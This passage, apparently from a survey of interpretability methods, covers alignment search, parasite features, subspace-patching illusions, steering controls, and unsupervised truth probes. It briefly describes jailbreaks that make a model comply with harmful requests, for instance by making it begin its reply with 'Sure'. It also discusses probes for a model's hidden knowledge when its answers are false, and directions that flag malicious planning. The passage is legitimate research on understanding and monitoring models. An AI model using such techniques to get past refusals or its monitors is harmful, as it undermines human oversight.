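Translations also make the vehicle of a representation harder to specify. In the small network, the vehicle for "the first pair match" is two hidden units. In the second circuit, no component or set of states plays the role of B₁. Geiger and colleagues suggest identifying the vehicle there with the operation that sets B₁, which includes replacing a rule. A description of that operation need not contain the word "match", but it is much less direct than a label like "unit 776".

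### Searching for an alignment

Training rarely produces a network as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues report a 2024 study of a network trained on hierarchical equality. No grouping of the network's individual units matched the circuit, but the circuit did match after the researchers rotated a hidden layer's activations so that the new coordinates measured directions instead of units. The rotation translates the activations into new coordinates, but this is a much smaller change than the conversion between the two circuits.

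The method for finding the rotation is distributed alignment search, or DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it in a general form. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates, *k*, that will stand for the variable. The search looks for an invertible function φ, which gives the activations new coordinates, by repeating these steps:

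1. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable's value taken from the source, and record the answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs, apply φ to both activations, and replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation, and let the later layers compute an output.
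4. Adjust φ so that the network gives the answer from step 1 a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in the search. φ and the choice of coordinates together make up the alignment map.

A probe learns from labels for Z, whereas DAS learns from the outputs an algorithm produces after a swap. The algorithm must compute Z for every training input to produce those outputs, so DAS also depends on the concept.

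### When every algorithm fits

In the original form of DAS, φ is a rotation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of tokens are.
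- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps, which are the kind that researchers use in practice.

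The proof constructs an alignment map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two units and the map converts the activation for the seventh input into (7, 7) and the activation for the twelfth into (12, 12). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so each can stand for any variable that the algorithm computes from the input. Replacing the first coordinate of (7, 7) with that of (12, 12) gives (12, 7). No input produces this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. The proof chooses one that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm after the matching swap. There are enough unused activations to do this for every combination.

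The map gets the right answers because they are built into it, much as Pimentel and colleagues' probe succeeds by storing a list of words and labels. Such a map can also match a network to an algorithm that uses an irrelevant concept. Suppose an algorithm computes E, whether a sentence has an even number of letters, and F, whether E has the same truth value as "the subject is plural". It chooses a plural verb if E equals F. This always gives the right verb, so some alignment map perfectly matches the algorithm to any network that meets the assumptions and always chooses the right verb. By this standard, the network would have a variable for whether the number of letters is even.

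### Alignments in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of different kinds, because a proof that such a map exists does not mean that a researcher could find it. For hierarchical equality, they used a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, whose inputs were four vectors of four numbers each. They compared the circuit with two other algorithms, one that computes only whether the first two vectors match before working out the answer, and one that copies the first vector.

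When φ was a rotation, the IIA of both equality algorithms fell substantially at the third layer, as in the earlier DAS study. When φ was a reversible neural network, which can compute nonlinear functions, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers, so the drop depended on the choice of map. A researcher who had tried only rotations might have concluded that the network compares the vectors early on and that the results are harder to change later.

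The algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, even though the theorem applies to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to fit the required function. On its own training data, the map reached more than 99 percent with 1,000 examples but never exceeded 55 percent with 1.28 million. In practice, a failure to match an algorithm may therefore come from the limits of the map rather than from anything the network lacks.

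The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent on hierarchical equality even in untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not predict this, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The maps probably succeed because a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input, and a powerful map can learn to turn this information into an activation that produces the right answer.

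Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models, using a task called indirect object identification. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. A program can compute the variable by comparing the names, without any concept of an indirect object.

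They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the 160 million and 410 million models learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, IIA was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of every size. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training on language than before.

Training did reduce how complicated the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 percent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later, and linear maps came close only once the model had finished training. On hierarchical equality, too, simpler maps gradually scored higher as the network learned.

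This pattern suggests that a better measure of whether a network implements an algorithm is how simple an alignment map can be and still succeed. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, they can match the network to almost any algorithm. Probing researchers face the same choice between linear probes and probes with hidden layers.

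### Limiting the maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that networks usually encode concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite linear findings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar. They also mention small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, but in 2025 they knew of no nonlinear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps' scores followed the model's performance more closely than nonlinear maps' scores did. Still, a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

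*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) raises a stronger objection to this reply. It shows that a linear map can match a network to an algorithm by connecting two unrelated directions. Its opening example is an algorithm that nobody would expect a language model to use, which chooses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine.

A version with two numbers shows how the connection works. Suppose the activation is (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". The first number records gender, and the later layers ignore it. They choose a plural verb if the second number is above 0, so both phrases get a singular verb. The researcher now measures both activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and gives "the man" the value that belongs to "the woman":

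(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second number is now positive, and the network produces a plural verb. Changing what looks like a representation of gender has switched the verb from singular to plural, even though the network never uses gender to determine the verb. The diagonal direction carried the difference in gender from the first number into the second.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can connect the two directions if the inputs are separated widely enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The subspace patching illusions that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024 are a special case in which the first direction has no effect on the network's later layers.

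They found parasite features in trained models too. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that lets subject gender control whether the model favours singular or plural verbs. The map applies a rotation and then a linear function to two of the new coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than the maps in ordinary DAS.

A researcher could easily take the other main example, two-digit addition, for a discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 and carry a 1. An algorithm for this might have a variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. Replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not produce such changes reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

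Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had used. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at an average of 99.12 percent. The model hardly needs the subspace to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The map for carrying could also use the same difference between inputs to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

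A plot of the two coordinates gave another sign. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. A researcher can check for this difference, or run the ablation, without naming any concept beyond those in the algorithm.

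The general definition of a parasite feature is harder to state without naming concepts. It requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is difficult to define for a neural network. One of the two conditions they consider sufficient is that the directions concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. To apply this condition, a researcher has to know what each direction is about. Researchers can report a high IIA without that knowledge, but they may need it to judge that the IIA is spurious.

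### Judging an alignment by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it. Even a very contrived translation lets the researcher control the network's output, at least in principle. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. An explanation of competence should help predict what the system will do with untested inputs.

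Their example is a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the circuit and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. A child who fails may have learned something that works only for faces. The intermediate state would then represent, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

Some evidence suggests that alignments can support such predictions for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which used linear maps to locate variables and found that they helped predict behaviour on variations of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a variation might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

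Testing whether a map generalises also helps identify some of the maps that succeed too easily. In a further experiment on indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA on the new names was low. A map that captured the ABAB pattern should have worked on the new names too, so this one had learned something about the particular names in its training set.

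But an ordinary test on new examples is not enough. The random networks scored over 80 percent on pairs that the search had not seen. These pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the map could generalise to them without finding anything the network had learned. A convincing test needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in some important way, and a comparison with a randomly initialised network would show how much the map can achieve by itself.

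Choosing those inputs can require the concept again. Holding out a set of names is mechanical once somebody has listed the names. But to move from faces to arrows, the researcher must recognise that two upward arrows are a case of the same relation as two smiles, just as extending the lists for probes required a concept. The algorithm still reduces the work, because it specifies what should follow once the new inputs have values for its variables.

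### One network, many algorithms

A good alignment does not show that its algorithm is the only one the network fits. According to Sutter and colleagues (2025), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that there can be more than one alignment map even for a fixed network and a fixed algorithm.

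The small equality network has both kinds of ambiguity. Its alignment map sets B₁ to 1 if *h*₁ = *h*₂, but another map could set B₁ to 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 0. The two maps agree on every input, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both positive. They disagree only if a researcher sets both units to 1. The first map would then count the pair as equal, but the later layers treat it as unequal, so only the second map predicts the output correctly.

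Letting the inputs be any numbers reveals a second algorithm that the network fits. The formula for the output makes Y positive exactly when the larger of *a* and *b* is more than 199 times the smaller. The second algorithm computes the sizes of the two differences and answers 0 when that condition holds and 1 otherwise. When every input is 0 or 1, it gives the same answers as the equality circuit, including after every swap, so an IIA of 100 percent on those inputs supports both equally.

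The two algorithms give different outputs for the input (0, 0.001, 0, 1). Neither pair is equal, so the equality circuit outputs 1. The differences within the pairs are 0.001 and 1, and the network outputs about 0.008, which counts as 0. Only the second algorithm predicts this.

A researcher could conclude that the network implements the second algorithm and has made no mistake. Or the network may implement the equality circuit imperfectly, by treating a very small difference as no difference. Geiger and colleagues discuss this kind of choice in connection with Harding's Misrepresentation criterion. If researchers always preferred the algorithm that matches a network most exactly, they could redescribe every error as correct behaviour. For an intermediate variable to misrepresent anything, they must sometimes prefer an algorithm that matches the network less exactly.

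Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the less accurate algorithm. It may be simpler and therefore predict new cases better, or the larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. If further training on pairs of numbers removed the mistake on (0, 0.001, 0, 1), that would favour the equality circuit. Whoever prepared the training data would have had to label that input by whether the numbers are equal.

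## From the effect of an intervention to a claim about a concept

Ablations, swaps and steering show that the output changes when a researcher changes certain activations. Researchers usually want to conclude something about a concept, for example that a chat model refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful. Suppose a researcher has found a direction *v* along which activations measure higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and that adding *v* makes the model refuse. The argument from this experiment to the conclusion has three premises:

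- Effect: changing the activations along *v* changes the output Y, here whether the model refuses.
- Specificity: Y changes because of the change along *v*, and not because the researcher has disturbed the network in some more general way.
- Correlation: the activations along *v* vary with Z, here whether the request is harmful.

The conclusion is that the network's representation of Z causes Y.

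Z appears only in the correlation premise and the conclusion. A researcher could state the other premises as facts about a list of coordinates and about how often the model's replies begin with "I can't help". The inference from numbers to a concept therefore depends entirely on the correlation, and *v* will vary with many properties of a request besides its harmfulness.

### Sufficiency and necessity

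Steering tests whether a change along *v* is sufficient to change the output, and ablation tests whether the model needs *v* to produce its usual output. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the model refuses whenever either of two directions is high. Adding either one to a harmless request produces a refusal. But if a harmful request raises both, the model still refuses after one is removed, so ablation would suggest that this direction does nothing. If the model instead refuses only when both are high, removing either one prevents the refusal, while adding one to a request that raises neither has no effect.

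*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* criticises researchers who patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the" mechanism. The patch shows that changing these components is enough to change the behaviour, but changing others might be enough too. The paper supports Heimersheim and Nanda's (2024) advice to test both sufficiency and necessity.

It also classifies necessity as a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on a particular prompt without the components, and describes such claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Defining "without the components" is harder, since the result of an ablation can depend on the reference value.

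Rerunning individual prompts also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests before steering and 70 after. Steering may have turned 20 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 45 answers into refusals and 25 refusals into answers. The second result would be odd if *v* represented harmfulness.

The strength of the steering also matters. If refusals rise steadily while the activations stay within the range that ordinary requests produce, the result is evidence about how the model normally works. If refusals appear only far outside that range, the researcher has found a way to control the model, but the model may never use *v* this way on its own. *Causality is Key* calls a steering vector a "control handle" and argues that more evidence is needed to show that the model represents the concept. For instance, the vector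 might combine several concepts, or other vectors might work equally well. The evidence would be stronger if the vector had the same effect on very different inputs and its effects combined with the model's other computations as the claim predicts.

### Controls for specificity

Adding any large vector to a network's activations might change its output, so researchers compare their vector with random ones of the same length. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this control and several others in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which studied whether language models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations.

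The researchers made a vector for each concept by prompting the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, taking the activation at the last token, and subtracting the average activation for English vocabulary words. The test prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers either added a concept vector at one of them or made no change, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The text was the same either way, so only the activations could indicate the right answer.

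| Model | Correct position, vector added (%) | Correct "none", no vector (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66 | 88 |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the ten positions. Random guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The researchers kept the 300 concepts on which each model did best in an earlier round, so the first column probably overstates how well the models do with concepts in general. The averages also hide some failures, such as LLaMA correctly answering "none" in only 13 percent of the trials without a vector when the labels were digits in a random order.

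With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance, so the size of the change can't explain the results. Accuracy was also low when the concept's name was put into the text instead of its vector being added. A search then found 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports a position at all. Swapping the outputs of these heads changed the reports more than swapping the outputs of random sets of 32 heads from the same layers.

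These controls are good evidence that the effect is specific to the concept vectors, but much weaker evidence that it matters which concepts the vectors stand for, because the right answer is a position and would be the same for any concept. Like the random directions in amnesic probing, the random vectors are also only a partial control, because later layers may respond more strongly to changes along concept vectors whatever those vectors stand for. A task whose right answer depended on the concept would better test whether the models use the vectors' content.

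Another control is to test abilities that the intervention shouldn't affect. If steering toward refusal also ruins the model's arithmetic, the model may be refusing because its processing has broken down. If its arithmetic is still normal, general damage is less likely. But this doesn't show that *v* represents harmfulness, because a direction for violent language could also produce refusals and leave arithmetic intact.

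### Testing rival concepts

To find out whether *v* represents harmfulness or violent wording, the researcher needs requests on which the two disagree:

| Request | Harmful | Violent wording |
|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour? | yes | yes |
| How do I bake bread? | no | no |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | no | yes |
| Write a letter that tricks a pensioner out of her savings. | yes | no |

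The last two requests separate these properties, just as "mice" and "bus" separated plurality from spelling.

It is harder to rule out that *v* represents the model's decision to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request. If the researcher labelled requests by whether the model refused them, *v* may just record that decision, and adding *v* would then be expected to cause refusals. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model complies with a harmful request, separate harmfulness from the decision. If the activations along *v* stay high on a successful jailbreak, *v* does not simply record the decision to refuse. But *v* also can't be all that determines whether the model refuses, because the model complied despite the high value.

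If the activations along *v* are low, *v* may record the decision. Or *v* may represent harmfulness, and the jailbreak made the model misrepresent the request as harmless. Harding's Misrepresentation criterion allows for errors like this, so the low value alone doesn't show which is true. The researcher could look for jailbreaks that work for a different reason, such as by making the model start its reply with "Sure". These should leave *v* high if it represents harmfulness, because they don't disguise the request. The researcher needs the concept of harmfulness to make this prediction.

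### The subspace-patching illusion

A direction can have the predicted effect and vary with Z even though the network doesn't normally use it to carry information about Z. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network. It computes three hidden values, *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), from an input *x*, and then outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Since *h*₂ is always 0, the output equals *x*.

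The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second would affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. The third carries the input to the output. Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and replace parts of the base activation with the source's values:

| Replacement | Activation | Output |
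|---|---|---:|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂ changes the output to 5, just as replacing *h*₃ would, but replacing both *h*₁ and *h*₂ completely has no effect. The diagonal direction correlates with the input because of *h*₁ and affects the output because of *h*₂. An ablation would not expose this, because zeroing the activation along the diagonal makes the output 0 for every input. The direction therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The direction is a special case of the parasite features described earlier.

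Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. To find where the model encodes which name comes first, they trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, a part of the layer that processes each position separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have computed so far. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values, but a matrix reduces them to 768 before they affect the rest of the model. Changes to the hidden values therefore have no effect along at least 2,304 dimensions, so the MLP has many disconnected directions.

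They measured success by how far the swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model now scores the wrong name higher on average, which is the aim of the swap. They also counted how often the model's answer switched. To test for the illusion, they patched only along the part of each direction that later weights do not cancel, which they call the row-space part.

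| Replacement | Fall in the score gap (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction, row-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction, row-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly widened the gap, but replacing only its component along a single direction nearly halved it. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later weights cancel. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. They conclude that patching the MLP direction activated a normally dormant pathway, while the residual-stream direction does encode the order of the names.

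### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In the tiny network, the output can be written as *x* − *x* + *x*. The diagonal direction contributes *x*, the perpendicular direction between *h*₁ and *h*₂ contributes −*x*, and *h*₃ contributes *x*. Described this way, the network carries the input in more than one way and two contributions cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in this example, but they find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a language model would contain pairs of directions that carry the same information and cancel out.

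Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion can reject a direction that is not illusory. They apply it to *h*₃. The row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This removes 80 percent of the effect, so *h*₃ would count as an illusion.

This figure depends on leaving the shorter vector at its new length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss entirely in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The test still doesn't help here, because the row-space part of the diagonal direction points the same way and also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than *h*₃ does. The test can be more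 informative in GPT-2, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions and different directions can have different row-space parts.

They object to the GPT-2 results because the MLP direction hardly worked. In their own experiments, interchange accuracy was about 4 percent for the MLP direction and 70 percent for the residual stream. They interpret 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure, so there was no success to explain as an illusion. They also point out that the score gap can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

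In GPT-2, however, the average gap before patching corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that gap by 46.7 percent lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. The answer stays the same, but this is a substantial effect for one direction. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three contributions of this size would switch the answer. So the MLP result is evidence that patching can create an effect the component doesn't normally have, but it doesn't show that directions with high interchange accuracy are often illusory.

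Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall. But Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether it matters that the patch combines a variation that normally has no effect with an effect that normally doesn't occur. It matters for the claim that the network's representation of Z causes Y, because that claim is about how the network produces Y when nobody intervenes. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the variation along *v* that goes with Z influences Y in ordinary runs. A researcher can test this premise without naming Z, by comparing a direction with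 the whole component that contains it and by checking whether patched activations resemble ordinary ones.

### Which actions count as making a model more honest

Researchers also have to decide which actions count as changing the concept. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions without an interpretation, which is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. An action is something someone does in the world, and an intervention is a change to a variable in the model.

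They illustrate the problem with a dialogue about two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia thinks A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that leaves A unchanged, she says her prediction was right. But she would have rejected any action that changed A, so her prediction could not have failed.

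Jørgensen and colleagues call Sofia's interpretation circular, and prove that under it every causal model that fits the original observations also passes every experimental test. They then show that four reasonable-looking requirements lead to the same circularity:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
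- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies between variables that the model rules out does not count as an intervention.

For actions that change the variables' distribution, any interpretation that meets all four conditions is circular. A researcher who wants a testable model has to give up at least one, for example by counting only the simplest action that sets a variable to the intended value as an intervention. If a study pays people to take up smoking and they also start exercising, this wouldn't count as an intervention on smoking alone, because taking up smoking without starting to exercise would be simpler.

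Interpretability researchers can make Sofia's mistake too. If adding *v* fails to cause refusals, a researcher could say that *v* wasn't the harmfulness direction and keep searching until some direction works. Distributed alignment search automates this kind of search, so researchers can find its claims false only by testing the finished map on new inputs.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified model, one extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model fitted to observations of total cholesterol alone predicts that one extra unit raises the score by 0.5, which is wrong whether the unit is LDL or HDL. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which action someone takes to raise it, so nobody can state the effect without specifying the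 action.

Making a language model more honest raises the same difficulty. Jørgensen and colleagues note that developers might try to do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, or with constitutional AI, which trains it using written principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention, as they would in an established experimental science. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a causal theory of a model's behaviour must specify which actions count, including how the model's other attributes may change.

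A claim about an undefined property is hard to refute, which is a strong reason to state the concept openly. Suppose a researcher claims that strengthening "property 7" makes a model admit its mistakes. One team adds a steering vector, and the model admits more mistakes. Another team trains the model on human ratings, and the model doesn't admit more. The researcher can always reply that the training did not strengthen property 7. A researcher who calls the property honesty, and says in advance that a more honest model states fewer things it has good evidence against, cannot dismiss the second result so easily, because the second team can check whether training made the model more honest in that sense before looking at whether it admits mistakes.

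A researcher could avoid naming the concept by claiming only that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, makes the model admit more mistakes. That claim specifies the intervention completely and is easy to test, but it gives no basis for predicting the effects of training on human ratings, or of adding a different vector to another model. Naming the concept "honesty" helps only if the researcher also gives a rule for applying the word, because two researchers may disagree about whether an honest model has to volunteer information.

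### Stating the estimand, the interventions and the equivalence class

*Causality is Key* proposes that researchers specify three things:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly.
- The intervention class is the set of changes to the network needed to estimate that quantity.
- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

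For the refusal experiment, the estimand could be the average change in the probability of refusal over a specified set of requests when a researcher adds *v* at layer 12. The intervention class could be all additions of *v* at that layer with strengths between 0 and 4. The equivalence class might then include "the request is harmful", "the request resembles ones the model learned to refuse" and every other property that would lead to the same measurements.

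A researcher can state the estimand and the interventions without naming any concept except "refusal", and can describe the equivalence class as all the properties that fit these results. The claim that *v* represents some property in this class is a kind of Ramsey sentence. It summarizes the evidence accurately, but the researcher can't use it to predict what will happen on a request that has some of those properties but not others. To find such a request, someone has to name at least two of the properties.

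The paper compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, telling whether a direction represents sentiment or topic requires film reviews in which one changes without the other.

A researcher who only wants to control a model might see no need for any of this. According to *Causality is Key*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend judging interpretability by success on practical test tasks chosen to represent the final goal. *Causality is Key* replies that success on a test task is informative only if it excludes explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. It cites steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. The reply is persuasive when the model will face new kinds of input,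 but a researcher who can test every input that matters has less need to exclude such explanations.

The paper also reports a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported, though this depends on how readers understand verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims. Two people who coded 30 papers found the same general pattern, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They write that "Validation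 is not identification", meaning that a high score on a test does not show that only one explanation could have produced it.

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would report each kind of evidence separately in an "evidence profile". Signal quality is how reliably a direction predicts a behaviour. Causal validation is whether adding or removing the direction changes the behaviour. Specificity covers whether unrelated abilities survive the intervention and whether the direction also responds to other behaviours. The proposal's example is a direction that seems to detect planning for malicious cyberattacks. It might predict such planning with an AUROC of 0.96 and pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, but also respond to harmless security exercises or difficult programming tasks. The causal results would still be correct, but the direction might represent long technical planning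 in general.

The proposal has no standard method for measuring whether a direction is specific to one behaviour. A researcher could fill in the entries for signal quality and causal validation using a file of labels, a list of coordinates and some measurements. But to test for specificity, someone must first think of the rival concepts, as with probes.

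## Finding an internal structure first and interpreting it afterwards

In the refusal example, the researcher started with a concept and looked for a direction to match it. Researchers can also first search the activations for a certain kind of structure, without using labels for Z, and then ask what it represents. If they can locate and test a structure before anyone interprets it, the evidence about it may not need a concept.

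### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find the knowledge stored in a language model even when its output is false. People don't always know the right answers, so they couldn't rely on labels. They relied instead on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, whichever one that is.

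Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text.
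4. Train the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when at least one of them is close to 0:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
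| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which answer counts as "yes". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the right answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, doesn't need labels.

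CCS found something closely related to the right answers on the ten datasets tested. Averaged over those datasets and five models, its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias toward one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrong answers in the prompt of a model called UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

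### Why the loss fits every yes-or-no property

CCS in effect looks for a property that satisfies this Ramsey sentence: there is a property that exactly one text in each pair has and that a linear probe can read from the activations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the condition on pairs does nothing to distinguish truth from other properties.

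A probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by classifying questions by any yes-or-no property, such as whether they have an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not, and let *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is [*h* − *h*]², which is 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Most of the training sets that Burns and colleagues used had 600 questions, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose one text from each pair, all with a loss of 0.

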